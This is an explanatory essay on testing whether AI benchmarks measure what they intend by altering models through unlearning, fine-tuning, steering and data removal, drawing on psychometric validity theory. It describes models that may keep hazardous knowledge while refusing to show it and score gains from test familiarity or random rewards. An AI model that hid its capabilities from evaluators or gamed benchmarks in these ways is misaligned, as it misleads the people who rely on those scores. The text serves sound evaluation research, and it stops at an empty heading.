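# Testing AI benchmarks by changing what they are meant to measure: fine-tuning, editing, unlearning, steering and data removal

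## What it means for a test to measure an attribute

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Researchers use benchmarks to measure what AI systems know, what they can do and how they tend to behave. A benchmark is valid if it measures what its makers intend. For a century, psychologists have had to judge the validity of tests for people mostly by comparing one set of scores with another. Researchers can check a language model benchmark more directly by changing what a model knows, giving it the test again and seeing whether the score changes.

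Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, ran such a trial on knowledge of dangerous biology. Their benchmark, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, uses 4,157 four-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry as a proxy for knowledge that could help someone build a weapon. They trained an open model, Zephyr-7B, to forget the hazardous material. Its accuracy on the biosecurity questions, many of them about viruses, fell from 65.5% to 29.3%, where guessing gives 25%. Its accuracy on MMLU, a broad exam in 57 academic subjects, fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%.

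The score may have fallen because the questions measure hazardous virology knowledge and the model lost that knowledge. But it would also fall if the model still had the knowledge and no longer gave it out. Li and colleagues raise this possibility, and they trained simple classifiers to read the answers off the model's internal signals. The classifiers did barely better than chance, which is evidence against hidden knowledge but doesn't rule it out, because a simple classifier finds only what is stored in an easily readable form. The training may also have done broader damage, since scores on introductory virology, which the researchers had hoped to spare, fell steeply too. *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs* (2025) gives an example from a model that had gone through the same kind of training. When asked how virology relates to medicine and biochemistry, that model gave an answer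 that scored 1, while the original model's answer scored at least 7.

Using unlearning to check a test can also become circular. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (2025) treats lower accuracy on the WMDP biosecurity questions as a sign of more successful forgetting, which assumes that the questions measure the knowledge being removed. Testing that assumption requires other evidence that the knowledge was removed. It is also not obvious which knowledge the questions require. In a keyword comparison, *SHRED* (2026) found that only 46.1% of the correct answers in WMDP's cybersecurity part shared even one long content word with the texts supplied for forgetting. For biosecurity the figure was 92.9%, though many of the matches were coincidental. If an answer was never in those texts, removing what they taught cannot fully explain why a model now gets the question wrong.

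### What there is to change in a model

A language model is a program that takes text as input and computes what is likely to come next. It does this using weights, which are numbers that store what the model has learned. Training adjusts the weights, which then stay fixed while people use the model. Zephyr-7B has about seven billion of them. Activations are the numbers the model computes for each new input as the text passes through its layers, and they show how the model is processing that input.

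Researchers have five main ways of altering a model. Fine-tuning continues training a finished model on a smaller set of chosen examples. Knowledge editing changes a model so that it gives a new answer about a chosen fact, such as the city where a building stands. Unlearning, the method in the virology case, is further training meant to remove chosen knowledge and leave the rest intact. Steering changes the activations while the model runs, usually by adding or removing a fixed pattern of numbers called a direction. In data ablation, researchers train otherwise identical models from scratch, with and without chosen material, and compare them.

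Any of these interventions can change a score at more than one point. The attribute is the property that a test is meant to measure, here knowledge of virology. Its expression is whether and how that knowledge shows in the model's output. The measurement pathway is everything between the attribute and the score, including the prompt, the answer format, the model's willingness to answer and the scoring rule. In Li and colleagues' set-up, the scorer takes whichever of the letters A, B, C and D the model rates as most probable, instead of using a written answer. Anything that disturbs the model's handling of lettered options will therefore look like ignorance of virology.

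### The realist definition

Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The Concept of Validity*, proposed a definition with two parts. A test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists, and if variations in the attribute causally produce variation in the outcomes of the test. The account is realist because it requires the attribute to be something in the world, apart from the scores. (Whether "reasoning" or "virology knowledge" names any such thing in a language model is itself in dispute.)

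Borsboom's doctoral thesis, *Conceptual Issues in Psychological Measurement*, gives the fullest statement of the reasoning, and much of it argues against judging a test by its correlations. The loudness of thunder and the intensity of lightning, for example, correlate almost perfectly because both depend on the strength and distance of the discharge. If validity were just correlation, a sound meter would be a valid instrument for measuring light. Similarly, height and weight correlate at about .80 in the general population, but a bathroom scale doesn't measure height. Correlations also depend on the sample. Among rods of equal length, a meter stick's readings cannot correlate with length, even though the stick measures every rod correctly. The causal claim still holds in this case because it is conditional: if the rods differed in length, the readings would differ too.

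Bigger language models trained on more text tend to do better at both virology and law. Scores on a virology benchmark and a law benchmark can therefore rise together across a whole range of models even if the two benchmarks respond to different things, and it is easy to mistake that correlation for evidence that they measure the same attribute.

For Borsboom, the definition requires only that differences in intelligence between people cause differences in their IQ scores, not that a person's intelligence causes that person's own score. Experiments that alter one model, however, show whether a change within that model changes its score. A leaderboard compares different models, so the experiments support its comparisons only to the extent that those models produce their answers in similar ways.

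Validity in this sense is all or nothing. Questions about a test's precision, or its bias against some group, arise only if it measures the attribute at all. A test can also be valid for several attributes at once. Borsboom's example is a gardener who judges the genetic quality of grass seed by the height of the grass. The method works, but if someone has mown half the lawn, the height also measures the presence of a lawn mower. A virology score may likewise respond to virology knowledge, reading skill and willingness to answer. The definition is therefore easier to satisfy than it looks, because a benchmark would be valid even if virology knowledge accounted for only a small part of the differences in scores. A finding that the score changes with the knowledge doesn't show how much the score also depends on other things.

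Borsboom also separates validity, a property that a test has or lacks whatever anyone knows about it, from validation, the activity of finding out whether the test has it. *Validity and Truth*, an earlier paper by Borsboom, van Heerden and Mellenbergh, compares the pair to truth and verification. It also concluded that the meaning of validity depends partly on one's theory of measurement. Under one theory IQ tests measure nothing, and under another every test trivially measures its own expected score. Borsboom later gave up that conclusion.

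McCullough (2017), in *When is a Measure of Oxytocin No Such Thing?*, applies the realist definition to laboratory assays for the hormone oxytocin. If researchers add a known amount of the hormone to a sample, they should be able to calculate that amount from the change in the readings. Some of the most popular assays fail this test, and McCullough concludes that their validity is in doubt. Psychologists can seldom change an attribute such as intelligence by a known amount. Borsboom does not require them to, since a causal relation can hold even where nobody can intervene. An intervention would also not be enough on his account, because validation should explain the process by which the attribute affects the score.

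### Networks and interpretations

The older and more influential account is Cronbach and Meehl's *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955). They define a construct as a postulated attribute whose meaning comes from its place in a nomological network, the system of laws that connects constructs with one another and with observations. Scores that fit the network's predictions support the claim that a test measures the construct. In their imagined example, a test of proneness to anxiety correlates .45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness, .68 with an existing anxiety scale, and hardly at all with social class.

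Cronbach and Meehl treat validity as a matter of degree and show how one might bound it. In their example, a creativity test correlates .40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge, and creativity is by definition independent of knowledge. At least 16% (.40 squared) of the creativity test's reliable variance is therefore unrelated to creativity. The test also correlates .60 with a laboratory problem that calls for some creativity, which gives a tentative lower bound of 36% (.60 squared). Creativity would then account for between 36% and 84% of the reliable variance.

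Borsboom objects that psychology has no network precise enough to single out one attribute. "Whatever goes with more general knowledge and less criminal behavior" fits intelligence, but also plenty of other things. Cronbach and Meehl admit that the networks are vague and expect research to fill them in. Borsboom replies that one can sensibly suspect that an IQ test measures intelligence before any such network exists, which is hard to explain if the network gives the word "intelligence" its meaning.

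The two sides disagree less about experiments than this quarrel suggests. Cronbach and Meehl rank retesting people after a deliberate intervention above retesting them after uncontrolled events in their lives. They cite the psychologist Harold Gulliksen on coaching, where a rise in a pupil's test score is evidence for the test if the pupil's schoolwork also improves, and evidence against it if the schoolwork does not. They also cite Stanley Porteus, who found that patients did worse on his maze test after brain operations but no worse on conventional verbal tests, and who argued that the maze was therefore the better measure of planfulness. Unlearning experiments have the same form, with one score falling while another holds steady. They also share a weakness with Porteus's argument, because the intervention may have removed more than the intended attribute, or a different one.

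Samuel Messick and Michael Kane apply validity to what people conclude from test scores rather than to the test itself. Borsboom reports that Messick saw validity as a judgment of how well evidence and theory support the inferences and actions that people base on scores. For Kane, validity belongs to the argument behind an interpretation. This makes sense because people, not tests, make claims about what is measured, and the same score can support one interpretation but not another. For example, Li and colleagues say that a low WMDP score suggests that a model lacks the knowledge to help with an attack, but a high score does not show that the model is dangerous, because it may be unable to combine its knowledge into a working sequence.

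Borsboom answers with a joke test that has a single item, "write down a number between 70 and 130." It is valid to interpret its scores as measuring no psychological attribute, yet the test is worthless. So a valid interpretation must be different from a valid test. The interpretation that matters is that the test measures the attribute, and the question is again whether it does. Altering a model and retesting it bears on this narrow question. It can't settle whether a company should hold back a release because of a virology score, which is a question of Messick's kind.

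### How benchmark makers argue for validity now

For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading machine learning and natural language processing conferences up to 2024. The paper describes a benchmark as a task and a metric that together represent a phenomenon. In GSM8K, for instance, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to answer grade-school word problems, and the metric is an exact match with the right answer.

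Of the 445 articles, 78.2% defined what they set out to measure, but almost half of those definitions were contested. Just over half (53.4%) gave some evidence of validity, which includes arguments that the tasks come from real work. Some articles made comparisons with other benchmarks of similar phenomena (35.2%), a human baseline (32.4%) or a more realistic setting (31.2%). Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. These shares are approximate because reviewers who coded the same articles agreed only moderately (a kappa of .524, where 1 is perfect agreement). The sample also leaves out benchmarks that companies release on their own. Bean and colleagues define construct validity as the degree to which a score gives evidence for claims about the phenomenon, which is closer to Messick's view than to Borsboom's. Their long, sensible checklist for benchmark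 makers doesn't include altering a model and testing it again.

Newer work uses the same arguments. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) treats the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions on laboratory methods and troubleshooting, as a measure of risk-relevant virology knowledge, and notes that virology experts developed and reviewed the questions. Expert review is good evidence of what the questions cover, but much weaker evidence of why one model scores higher than another. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) examines fifty-six benchmarks for convergent validity (whether measures that should correlate do) and discriminant validity (whether measures that should be distinct are).

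### Why models suit the experiment

The standard statistical theory of tests requires the same person to take the same test over and over with no trace of the earlier attempts. No person can do this, and Borsboom recalls that Mellenbergh, who taught the course where Borsboom first met the theory, proposed brainwashing people between tests. A language model can meet the requirement because each run starts from the same weights and carries nothing over. If the software always picks the most probable answer, the result is the same each time, apart from small hardware effects.

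Copying a model is just as easy. A researcher can alter one copy and keep another as the control, and the two will differ only in the alteration, whereas two groups of people are alike only on average. Researchers can also undo the change by restoring the original weights or switching off the steering. The changes to Porteus's patients were permanent. Where developers publish the training data, researchers can look up what a model was trained on, or train a new one without some of it. All this requires access to weights or data, which companies mostly keep private for their strongest models, so the experiments rely heavily on open models.

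*Simulating Novice Students Using Machine Unlearning and Relearning in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the basic design. The researchers applied unlearning in increasing doses, with five random seeds (starting values for the chance elements of a run), and gave the altered and original models the same multiple-choice questions. The altered model's accuracy dropped from about 0.75 at the lowest dose to below 0.5 at the two-fifths mark and beyond, while the original stayed near 0.85 throughout. Noise in the test cannot explain the drop. The paper attributes it to a progressive loss of the targeted knowledge, but the comparison with the original model shows only that the unlearning procedure lowered the scores. To show that the loss of knowledge lowered them, the researchers would need a procedure that changes the knowledge and little else, along with separate evidence that the knowledge had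 changed.

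## What changing an attribute can show about its measure

When unlearning lowers a virology score, several things should happen in order. The extra training reduces the model's knowledge of virology, which is the attribute. The loss changes the expression of that knowledge, so the model now finds some wrong answers more probable than the right ones. The answer format turns those probabilities into a choice of letter, and the scoring rule turns the choices into a percentage:

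intervention → attribute → expression → answer format → score

A researcher controls the intervention at the start of this chain and observes the score at the end. Validity, in the realist sense, is a claim about the part of the chain from the attribute to the score. The experiment is therefore evidence about validity only if the intervention changed the attribute and did not affect the score some other way. For example, teaching a model to refuse questions about viruses acts directly on the expression of the attribute, and disrupting how it handles lettered options acts on the answer format.

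Researchers can examine the later links separately by changing the tasks but not the model. *Beyond Answers, Traces, and Efficiency* (Kim and Kim, 2026) proposes this for reasoning puzzles. Some changes alter the colors or positions of objects but keep the relation that solves the puzzle, and a model that has learned the relation should respond as before. Others alter the relation itself, and the model's responses should change to match. Researchers could similarly reorder the options on a virology test, or replace them with a blank for a written answer. If unlearning lowers the multiple-choice score but not the written-answer score, the format is the more likely cause. Kim and Kim acknowledge that it can be hard to tell whether a change altered only the intended structure.

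### Woodward's conditions

The philosopher James Woodward worked out what conditions a manipulation must meet to show that one thing causes another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* uses a barometer as an example of how a manipulation can mislead. Atmospheric pressure affects both the barometer and the weather, so low readings go with storms. If an experimenter sets the dial at random, the correlation disappears, because the dial doesn't cause storms. But if the experimenter sets the dial to match the pressure, the correlation remains. A drug trial can mislead in another way, because giving patients a useless drug may help them recover through the placebo effect of being treated.

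A good intervention is "surgical": it can affect the outcome only by way of the supposed cause. Woodward's four conditions spell this out. Applied to an attribute and a score, they are:

1. The intervention alone sets the level of the attribute, overriding whatever set it before.
2. The intervention does not affect the score by a route that bypasses the attribute.
3. Nothing that brings about the intervention also affects the score by a route that bypasses the attribute.
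4. The intervention leaves the score's other causes as they were, except those on the path that runs through the attribute.

Unlearning seldom meets condition 1 in full, because the original training still shapes what the model knows. Philosophers call this a soft intervention. Copying helps a great deal with condition 3, since the altered model and its control start out identical. A researcher can still violate this condition by training twenty copies and reporting the one with the lowest virology score. If that copy happened to develop trouble with lettered options, this lowered its score and so led the researcher to choose it. Refusal violates condition 2 as the placebo effect does, and general damage to the model's reading ability violates condition 4.

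On this account, the causal effect is the difference between the scores at two levels of the attribute, in the same background circumstances. The size of the effect can depend on those circumstances. For example, if a model refuses every question about viruses, removing its virology knowledge will not change its score, even on an excellent test.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that the conditions can mention causes without assuming what the experiment is meant to find out, because a researcher needs to know about other routes from the intervention to the outcome but not about the relation under test. This is a fair argument, but the requirement is hard to meet when testing a benchmark. To learn whether knowledge changes the score, the researcher must already have a good idea of what else the training changed.

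### Fat-handed interventions

An intervention is fat-handed if it changes other relevant variables along with its target. Eronen (2018) argues in *Causal Discovery and the Problem of Psychological Interventions* that interventions on psychological variables are likely to be both fat-handed and soft, and that researchers lack the conceptual tools to draw causal conclusions from them.

Eronen and Bringmann (2021), in *The Theory Crisis in Psychology*, explain why. Psychologists cannot change a thought or feeling directly. They have to use instructions, tasks and other stimuli, which are too coarse to change one mental state alone. For example, they cannot weaken someone's feeling of control without also affecting motivation, attention or anxiety. They can also measure these states only indirectly, from behavior or what people report, so it is hard to find out what an intervention changed, and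 therefore how fat-handed it was.

Eronen and Bringmann's main example is ego depletion, the theory that self-control is a resource that runs down with use. In a typical experiment, people resist a plate of cookies and then do worse on a difficult puzzle. They may have used up their self-control, but they may also be annoyed or have lost interest. An intervention can also fail to change the attribute it is meant to change. Experimenters often try to deplete self-control by having people cross out letters according to complicated rules, but Eronen and Bringmann cite a study by Wimmer and colleagues that found no evidence that this task affects self-control.

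Psychologists often induce a feeling of lacking control by asking people to recall an event they could not control. Bukowski, Potoczek and colleagues (2024), in *What do we manipulate when reminding people of (not) having control?*, coded what people wrote and found that memories of having control and of lacking it also differed in how emotional they were and in which part of life they concerned. In a further experiment with 506 people and three versions of the task, the conditions again differed in emotionality as well as in a general sense of control. Any later effect on, say, belief in conspiracy theories could therefore come from the emotion rather than the lack of control.

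Language models seem easier to study this way than people, because researchers can change a model's weights and activations directly and record every number it computes. But they can't isolate "knowledge of virology" among those numbers and change only that, because a model stores many things in overlapping patterns across the same activations. An edit can therefore affect several functions even if it changes only a few features, as *Neural FOXP2* (2026) notes of its own method for steering a model between languages. Eronen also points out that findings about groups of people don't establish what causes what in any one person, but copying a model removes that difficulty.

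### Four possible results

After altering a model, researchers can give it discriminant tests (controls), whose scores should stay the same, and convergent tests, whose scores should move with the target benchmark's. Suppose a team tries to remove a model's knowledge of virology, then retests it on a virology benchmark and on control exams in law and chemistry. Four results are possible.

| Virology score | Control scores | Simplest explanation | Rival explanations |
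|---|---|---|---|
| Falls | Hold | The benchmark responds to virology knowledge. | The model withholds answers about viruses. The training removed a neighboring attribute, such as general biology, that no control covers. |
| Falls | Fall | The training did broad damage. | The training upset an answer format that all the tests share. The controls themselves require some virology. |
| Holds | Hold | The benchmark does not respond to virology knowledge. | The training left the knowledge in place. The loss was too small for the benchmark to register. |
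| Holds | Fall | The training missed virology and damaged something else. | The training did remove the virology, and the benchmark does not respond to it. |

A model that refuses only questions about viruses will show a lower virology score and steady controls, the same pattern the benchmark's makers would hope to see. Controls in other subjects can't detect this refusal. A convergent test, meaning another measure of virology, might detect it if that measure doesn't depend on the model's willingness to answer.

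The choice of controls also matters. A law exam is so remote from virology that its score would probably hold even if the training had removed all of the model's knowledge of biology. A microbiology exam is more sensitive to such overreach, but some of its questions require virology, so a modest fall in its score would be the right result. To say how much each control score should change, researchers need an account of how the attributes depend on one another, which Cronbach and Meehl's nomological network was meant to provide. Any fixed list of controls can also miss changes that nobody thought of. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) uses an automated search to look for them.

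If every score falls, the experiment provides little evidence for or against the benchmark, though comparing the sizes of the falls can help. In Li and colleagues' experiment, the biosecurity score lost many more points than the broad exam score, and general damage would have to be very uneven to cause that difference. But a point on one test is not equivalent to a point on another, and a score that starts near the guessing rate has little room to fall.

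If the virology score holds while the control scores fall, the natural explanation is that the intervention changed the wrong abilities, because nothing yet suggests that the model lost any virology knowledge. If separate evidence showed that it had, the result would count against the benchmark.

### When the score does not move

A null result, in which the target score doesn't change, can mean that the test is invalid, that the manipulation failed, or that the model compensated for the loss. When researchers disable one component of a model, other components sometimes take over its function, which researchers call the Hydra effect. A strong intervention can therefore have little effect on the output.

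*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) reports a null result that is hard to interpret. The researchers tried to push a model toward a particular action by steering its activations during the last stretch of reasoning before it chose. This produced the intended action in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as steering in a random direction. The action may not depend on what they steered, or they may have used the wrong direction. They needed a positive control to tell which, meaning a direction already known to work in that model, but none was available. Skipping part of one layer changed the action in up to 29.2% of cases, which shows that the choice could be disturbed, but that intervention wasn't aimed at any particular action.

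*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026) gives a more informative null result. It tests whether a model's own reports can measure changes inside it. Ferrara altered the internal computations of eight open models and asked each one whether anything had changed. In sham runs, Ferrara asked the same questions without altering anything. The models' answers separated real alterations from shams with a score of 0.5007, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

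To check that the set-up could register a true report, Ferrara fine-tuned a model to report such alterations and put it through the same procedure. It classified all 100 altered runs and all 100 sham runs correctly. The alterations did leave something to report, since a simple classifier that read the activations detected them with 95.8% accuracy in one model and 75.0% in another, where chance is 50%. Success with a specially trained model shows only that the procedure can pick up a strong signal, so Ferrara also used an equivalence test, which puts a limit on how large a missed effect could be. The limit was 0.15 percentage points on the same scale.

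One of the eight models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, gave the same yes-or-no answer every time, so its answers couldn't separate altered runs from shams. Its confidence in those answers separated them with a score of 0.647, which shows that the alteration had affected the model's output in a way the yes-or-no format hid. A benchmark that records only the chosen letter could likewise miss a real change in knowledge if the model became less sure of the right answer but still chose it.

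### The manipulation check

A manipulation check is separate evidence that an intervention changed the attribute it was aimed at. *How do manipulation checks interfere with the inference of causal relationships?* (Han and Lee, 2024) describes two ways an experiment can go wrong even though the outcome changes. In the first, the intervention affects the outcome directly without changing the attribute. In the second, it changes both the attribute and the outcome, but the attribute has no effect on the outcome. A manipulation check can detect only the first problem. For example, if unlearning removes virology knowledge and also disrupts the answer format, the check will succeed and the score will fall, even if virology knowledge has no effect on the score.

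Even so, many experiments have no manipulation check. Chester and Lasko, cited by Bukowski and colleagues, counted 348 manipulations in 49 articles from a leading social psychology journal. For 48% of them, the only support was that the manipulation looked plausible, and only a third had a manipulation check. Some checks also measure the wrong thing. People who have just recalled a time when they lacked control may confirm that they lacked control then, which doesn't show that they feel that way now. Similarly, if unlearning trains a model to say that it knows nothing about viruses, that answer doesn't show that the knowledge is gone.

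In research on people, a manipulation check can disturb what is being studied, because asking about anxiety may change how anxious someone is. *Are Manipulation Checks Necessary?* therefore suggests that it is often best to establish beforehand, in pilot studies, that a manipulation works. This problem does not arise with a language model, because researchers can run the check and the benchmark separately on the same weights.

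Some psychologists include the manipulation check in their analysis as an intermediate step, to test whether the intervention affects the outcome through the attribute. Han and Lee simulated this method and found that its estimates become unstable when the manipulation succeeds and the check is accurate. The check then carries almost the same information as the manipulation, so the analysis can't separate their effects. Unlearning in increasing doses could have the same problem if knowledge, willingness to answer and general competence all decline together.

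### The circle, and ways to loosen it

A manipulation check becomes circular if it is another multiple-choice virology test, because its validity is as uncertain as the benchmark's. Scores on both tests may fall because the model lost the knowledge, or because it now refuses to answer or mishandles the answer letters. Adding more tests of the same kind would not distinguish between these explanations.

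One way to reduce this circularity is to use models whose knowledge follows from their training. *OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025) did this with TOFU, a set of questions and answers about 200 fictitious authors, whom a model could not have learned about elsewhere. The researchers trained 30 models on material that included the target facts, in varied forms such as biographies and paraphrases, and 30 on similar material without them. They scored each of twelve measures of knowledge by the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen model with the facts above a randomly chosen model without them. ROUGE, which counts the words that a model's answer shares with the correct answer, scored 0.79, so it put about one pair in five in the wrong order. Truth Ratio, which compares the probabilities a model assigns to correct and incorrect answers, scored 0.95.

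This avoids the circularity, because the training history replaces a second test. But a measure that distinguishes models that learned something from models that never did may still misjudge a model that learned it and then went through unlearning. When Dorna and colleagues retrained models that Truth Ratio had classed as unlearned, their scores rose much faster than those of a model trained on the facts for the first time. The retrained models had presumably kept something that Truth Ratio did not detect.

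Researchers can also check a model's internal activations for knowledge that unlearning was meant to remove. In *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, Lee, Kim and Jo (2026) take the activations that an unlearned model computes just before it would give a fact, insert them into the original model at one layer, and let the original model finish the computation. If the original model still gives the right answer a high probability, the inserted activations carried the knowledge. If the probability drops as far as it does with activations from a model that was never trained on the fact, the knowledge is gone at that layer. The method combines the results from all the layers into a score from 0 (intact) to 1 (erased).

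Lee and colleagues tested the score on models that had missed a known share of the target facts. A model with about a billion weights scored 0.153 when it had missed 10% of the facts and 0.496 when it had missed 50%. The scores of 0.002 for missing nothing and 1.000 for missing everything follow almost automatically from how the scale is built. This test is close to what McCullough wanted for oxytocin assays, where measurements should recover a known dose.

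Two internal checks can still disagree. For one model in the same study, trained to avoid the correct answer "historical fiction", the logit lens gave an erasure score of 0.801 and activation patching gave 0.209. The logit lens is an older technique that decodes a model's intermediate activations with that model's final layer. Lee and colleagues' plausible explanation is that unlearning can rearrange the activations so that a fixed decoder no longer reads them, while the original model's remaining layers still can. Patching also has limits. It shows what the original model can recover from the activations, which may be more than the unlearned model can use, and so far it works on short factual answers.

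All of these checks rely on assumptions, so it helps to combine checks whose assumptions differ. In *Causal inference on human behaviour*, Bailey, Jung and colleagues (2024) recommend this for studies of people and call it triangulation. Researchers compare estimates from experiments with estimates from observational data and ask why they agree or differ. Eronen and Bringmann similarly put more trust in phenomena that scientists can detect in several independent ways. For example, a model that refuses to answer would make two multiple-choice tests misleading at once, but would not obviously do the same to activation patching. Similarly, scrambling a model's internal code so that a classifier can't read it doesn't change the record of what the model was trained on.

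### An invented example

An example with invented figures shows how much these precautions help. Suppose that unlearning has a 0.7 probability of removing the knowledge. If the benchmark is valid, the score falls with probability 0.9 when the unlearning worked and, through some side effect, with probability 0.2 when it failed. If the benchmark is invalid, the score falls with probability 0.3 whether or not the unlearning worked.

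The probability of a fall, given a valid benchmark, is then

0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69,

against 0.30 for an invalid one. A fall therefore favors validity by 0.69 to 0.30, or 2.3 to 1. Someone who had given the benchmark an even chance of being valid should now put it at about 70%.

If a manipulation check succeeds and raises the probability that the unlearning worked from 0.7 to 0.95, the probability that a valid benchmark's score falls becomes 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.865. A fall then raises the odds that the benchmark is valid from even to 2.9 to 1. If good controls also rule out most of the side effects that could lower an invalid benchmark's score, and so cut the probability that its score falls from 0.3 to 0.1, the odds after a fall become 8.7 to 1, or a probability of about 90%.

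Subtracting each probability from 1 gives the probability of a null result. Without precautions, the score holds with probability 0.31 if the benchmark is valid and 0.70 if it is not, so a null result is evidence against validity, with a likelihood ratio of 2.3 to 1.

| Precautions | If the score falls, odds for validity | If the score holds, odds against validity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.3 to 1 | 2.3 to 1 |
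| Manipulation check | 2.9 to 1 | 5.2 to 1 |
| Controls | 6.9 to 1 | 2.9 to 1 |
| Both | 8.7 to 1 | 6.7 to 1 |

On these figures, controls do most to strengthen a positive result, and the manipulation check does most to strengthen a null one. When a valid benchmark's score holds, the usual reason is that the unlearning failed, which accounts for 0.24 (0.3 × 0.8) of the 0.31 probability of that result. The check makes such a failure unlikely. But even certainty that the unlearning worked could raise the odds after a fall only to 3 to 1 (0.9 to 0.3), because side effects would still lower an invalid benchmark's score 30% of the time.

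How much the precautions help depends on what they can detect. If the model has learned to refuse questions about viruses and the check is another multiple-choice test, success on the check should barely raise the 0.7. A control exam in law would not lower the 0.3 much either, because the model still answers questions about law.

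## Fine-tuning that raises scores with and without raising the capability

Fine-tuning is usually meant to raise a benchmark score, unlike unlearning, which is expected to lower it. A model that answers half the questions on a mathematics benchmark may answer three quarters of them after further training on mathematics problems. It may have become better at mathematics, but the score can rise just as much if the model could already do the mathematics before the training, or if it has only become used to the test.

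In supervised fine-tuning, software takes an example, such as a math problem with a worked solution, and computes the probability the model assigns to each successive word of the solution. It then calculates whether slightly increasing or decreasing each weight would make those words more probable, and adjusts the weights accordingly. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own answers, each answer receives a reward, and the adjustments make the rewarded answers more probable. Both procedures favor any change that produces the desired answers, whether or not it improves mathematical ability.

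The training can therefore change three things. It can add to the capability, so that the model solves problems it could not solve before under any prompt. It can change how the model uses a capability it already has, for example by making it use its best method more often. Or it can make the model familiar with the test's format or with the questions themselves. A score meant to track mathematical ability should respond only to the gain in capability.

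### Training on the test task

In *Training on the Test Task*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) studied what happens when developers train models with a benchmark's type of task in mind, for instance by adding multiple-choice questions to the training data. This does not require the benchmark's own questions, and the researchers consider it acceptable or at least unavoidable.

They tested 56 base models (models without chat training), with between 70 million and 70 billion weights, on MMLU and GSM8K. They separated the models that developers had trained before November 2023 from the later ones, because around then developers began to report practices of this kind. To compare models of different sizes, they fitted the equation

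A = α max(0, log C − c) + θN + r

Here A is accuracy, C is the computation used in pretraining, c is the point below which models only guess, and r is the guessing rate. N is 1 for a newer model and 0 for an older one, so θ is the newer models' average lead at equal computation. θ was about 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

The researchers then gave every model the same further training before testing it. For MMLU they used about 100,000 questions from other multiple-choice benchmarks, and for GSM8K about 600,000 mathematics problems. The older models gained much more, and the newer models' lead became small and no longer statistically significant. On GSM8K, models moved 7.7 places in the rankings on average, and one moved 21.

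The lead could have come from something else that newer models have in common, so Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also tried to reproduce it among older models. When they fine-tuned only some of these models, those took a similar lead over the rest. The lead disappeared after further training for all of them.

The researchers also changed the format of the questions. ARC and HellaSwag, two other benchmarks, normally use a "cloze" format, in which the model sees no lettered options and the scorer takes the answer to which the model assigns the highest probability as a continuation of the question. The newer models had no significant lead in that format, but they had a large one when the researchers rewrote the same questions with lettered options. When the researchers converted MMLU from lettered options to the cloze format, the newer models' lead disappeared. The models' knowledge was the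 same in both formats, so much of the newer models' advantage on MMLU must have come from skill with lettered options.

*LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) tracks when, within a single training run, a model becomes able to retrieve facts in different question formats. The model could complete sentences after 70,000 training steps and answer multiple-choice questions after 99,000, but it needed 868,000 for multiple-choice questions with a negation.

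The evidence on GSM8K is weaker because it rests on the extra training alone, and training on 600,000 mathematics problems could teach a model some mathematics. If the newer models had learned more mathematics, giving the older ones the same training would also close the gap. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) partly avoids this problem by adapting each model to the task through reinforcement learning at test time, with no separate training data. The models' rankings on GSM8K and on MathQA, another mathematics benchmark, then agree more closely. A convergent test should give this result if unequal familiarity with the tasks had been hiding a common ability.

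### Random rewards

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, raised a mathematics score with training that contained no information about which answers were right. They used a standard form of reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to each problem, and the algorithm makes answers with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely. Normally a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, but they replaced this rule with increasingly poor ones. Their model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, scored 49.4% before this training on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems.

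| What earned the reward | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The original model's most common answer | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required box | 13.8 |

Llama and OLMo models, from other developers, mostly gained nothing from the wrong or random rewards, and some got worse.

Shao and colleagues attributed much of the gain to the model expressing a capability it already had. Before training, 65% of the Qwen model's answers contained Python code, which the model wrote out but could not run. Answers with code were right 60.9% of the time, and answers without it 28.0%. Under the wrong and random rewards, the share with code rose to about 90% or more. To test whether the code was responsible, the researchers made the original model begin every answer with "Let's solve this using Python." Its score rose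 to 64.4%, while a Llama model's fell from 36.8% to 15.2%. A follow-up post, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, reports that an irrelevant prompt raised the Qwen model's score by 19.4 points over the default prompt. A prompt does not change the weights, so these gains cannot come from a new capability.

Code explains only some of the gains. When the researchers rewarded only answers without Python, the gain from rewarding the answer box disappeared, but the gain on MATH-500 from rewarding wrong answers remained.

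It is also unclear how a coin toss can favor one habit over another, since on average it pushes every answer up as often as down. Shao and colleagues point to clipping, which limits how far the algorithm can move a word's probability at once. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a limit of 20%. A word with probability 0.5 must stay between 0.4 and 0.6. For a word at 0.85, the upper limit is 1.02, and since no probability can exceed 1, clipping doesn't restrict its rise. Random pushes would then tend to strengthen whatever the model already preferred. But in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) found that clipping affected at most 0.2% of words in the Qwen model's training, and that the score often improved when they switched it off.

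### Did the models remember the answers?

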